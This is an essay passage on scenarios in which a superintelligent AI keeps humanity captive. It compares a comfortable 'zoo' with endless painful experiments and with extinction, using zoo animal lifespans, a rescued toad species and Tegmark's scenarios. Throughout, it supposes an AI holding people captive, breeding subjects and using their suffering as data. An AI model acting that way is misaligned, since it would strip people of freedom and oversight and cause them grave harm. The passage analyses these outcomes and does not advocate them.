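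Real zoos have mixed results. Most mammal species that researchers have compared live longer in zoos than in the wild, where many animals starve or get eaten. But female African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of about 17 years, compared with 56 years in a Kenyan national park, excluding those killed by people. The zoo elephants had food and vets, so their keepers evidently failed to give them something else they needed. An AI that understood people perfectly could avoid such mistakes if it had a reason to.

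One view is that almost any survival is better than extinction. Many people in prisons and refugee camps want to go on living, and captives can still have friends, children and jokes. Their situation could also improve. The Kihansi spray toad died out in the wild after a dam cut off most of the water to its gorge in Tanzania, but it survived in two American zoos, and conservationists began returning toads to the gorge in 2012. People in an AI's zoo might be freed if the AI's goals changed or another AI intervened. However, the toads had keepers who wanted to send them home, and an AI that was merely curious about people would have no such wish.

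The opposite view is that some lives are worse than no life at all. An AI that used suffering as data could keep its subjects alive and breed more when it needed them. Some researchers consider suffering on an enormous scale worse than extinction for this reason. The longer the AI stayed interested, the more people would be affected. If it kept a population of one million for a million years, and each person lived for 80 years, 12.5 billion people would live in total. That would be very good if their lives were good, but it would be terrible if the AI used them for painful experiments, and it might then be better for the AI to lose interest.

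A comfortable life without freedom lies between these extremes. *Living with AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a managed "Eden" where people have no suffering, conflict or unmet needs, but also no agency and nothing to strive for. It acknowledges that a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by how much welfare they contain, might still call this a good world. But someone who valued only happiness might prefer to replace the people with happier simulations. Anyone who objects to that probably values something besides happiness, such as freedom or the survival of particular people, and captivity may already have taken some of that away.

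People who care about nature have a similar disagreement. If an AI kept every species of frog in tanks and cleared the ponds, a conservationist who counted species would record no extinctions, but someone who valued wild ecosystems would think most of what mattered was gone. An animal-welfare campaigner would ask about conditions in the tanks, and might even prefer a good tank to a pond where herons eat the frogs.

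In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark said he had misgivings about all twelve of his scenarios, even though he tried to make them sound positive. A comfortable zoo still seems clearly better than extinction, because the people in it could value their lives and might one day leave. Endless painful experiments seem clearly worse than extinction. An AI motivated only by curiosity would choose between the zoo and the experiments based on which taught it more.
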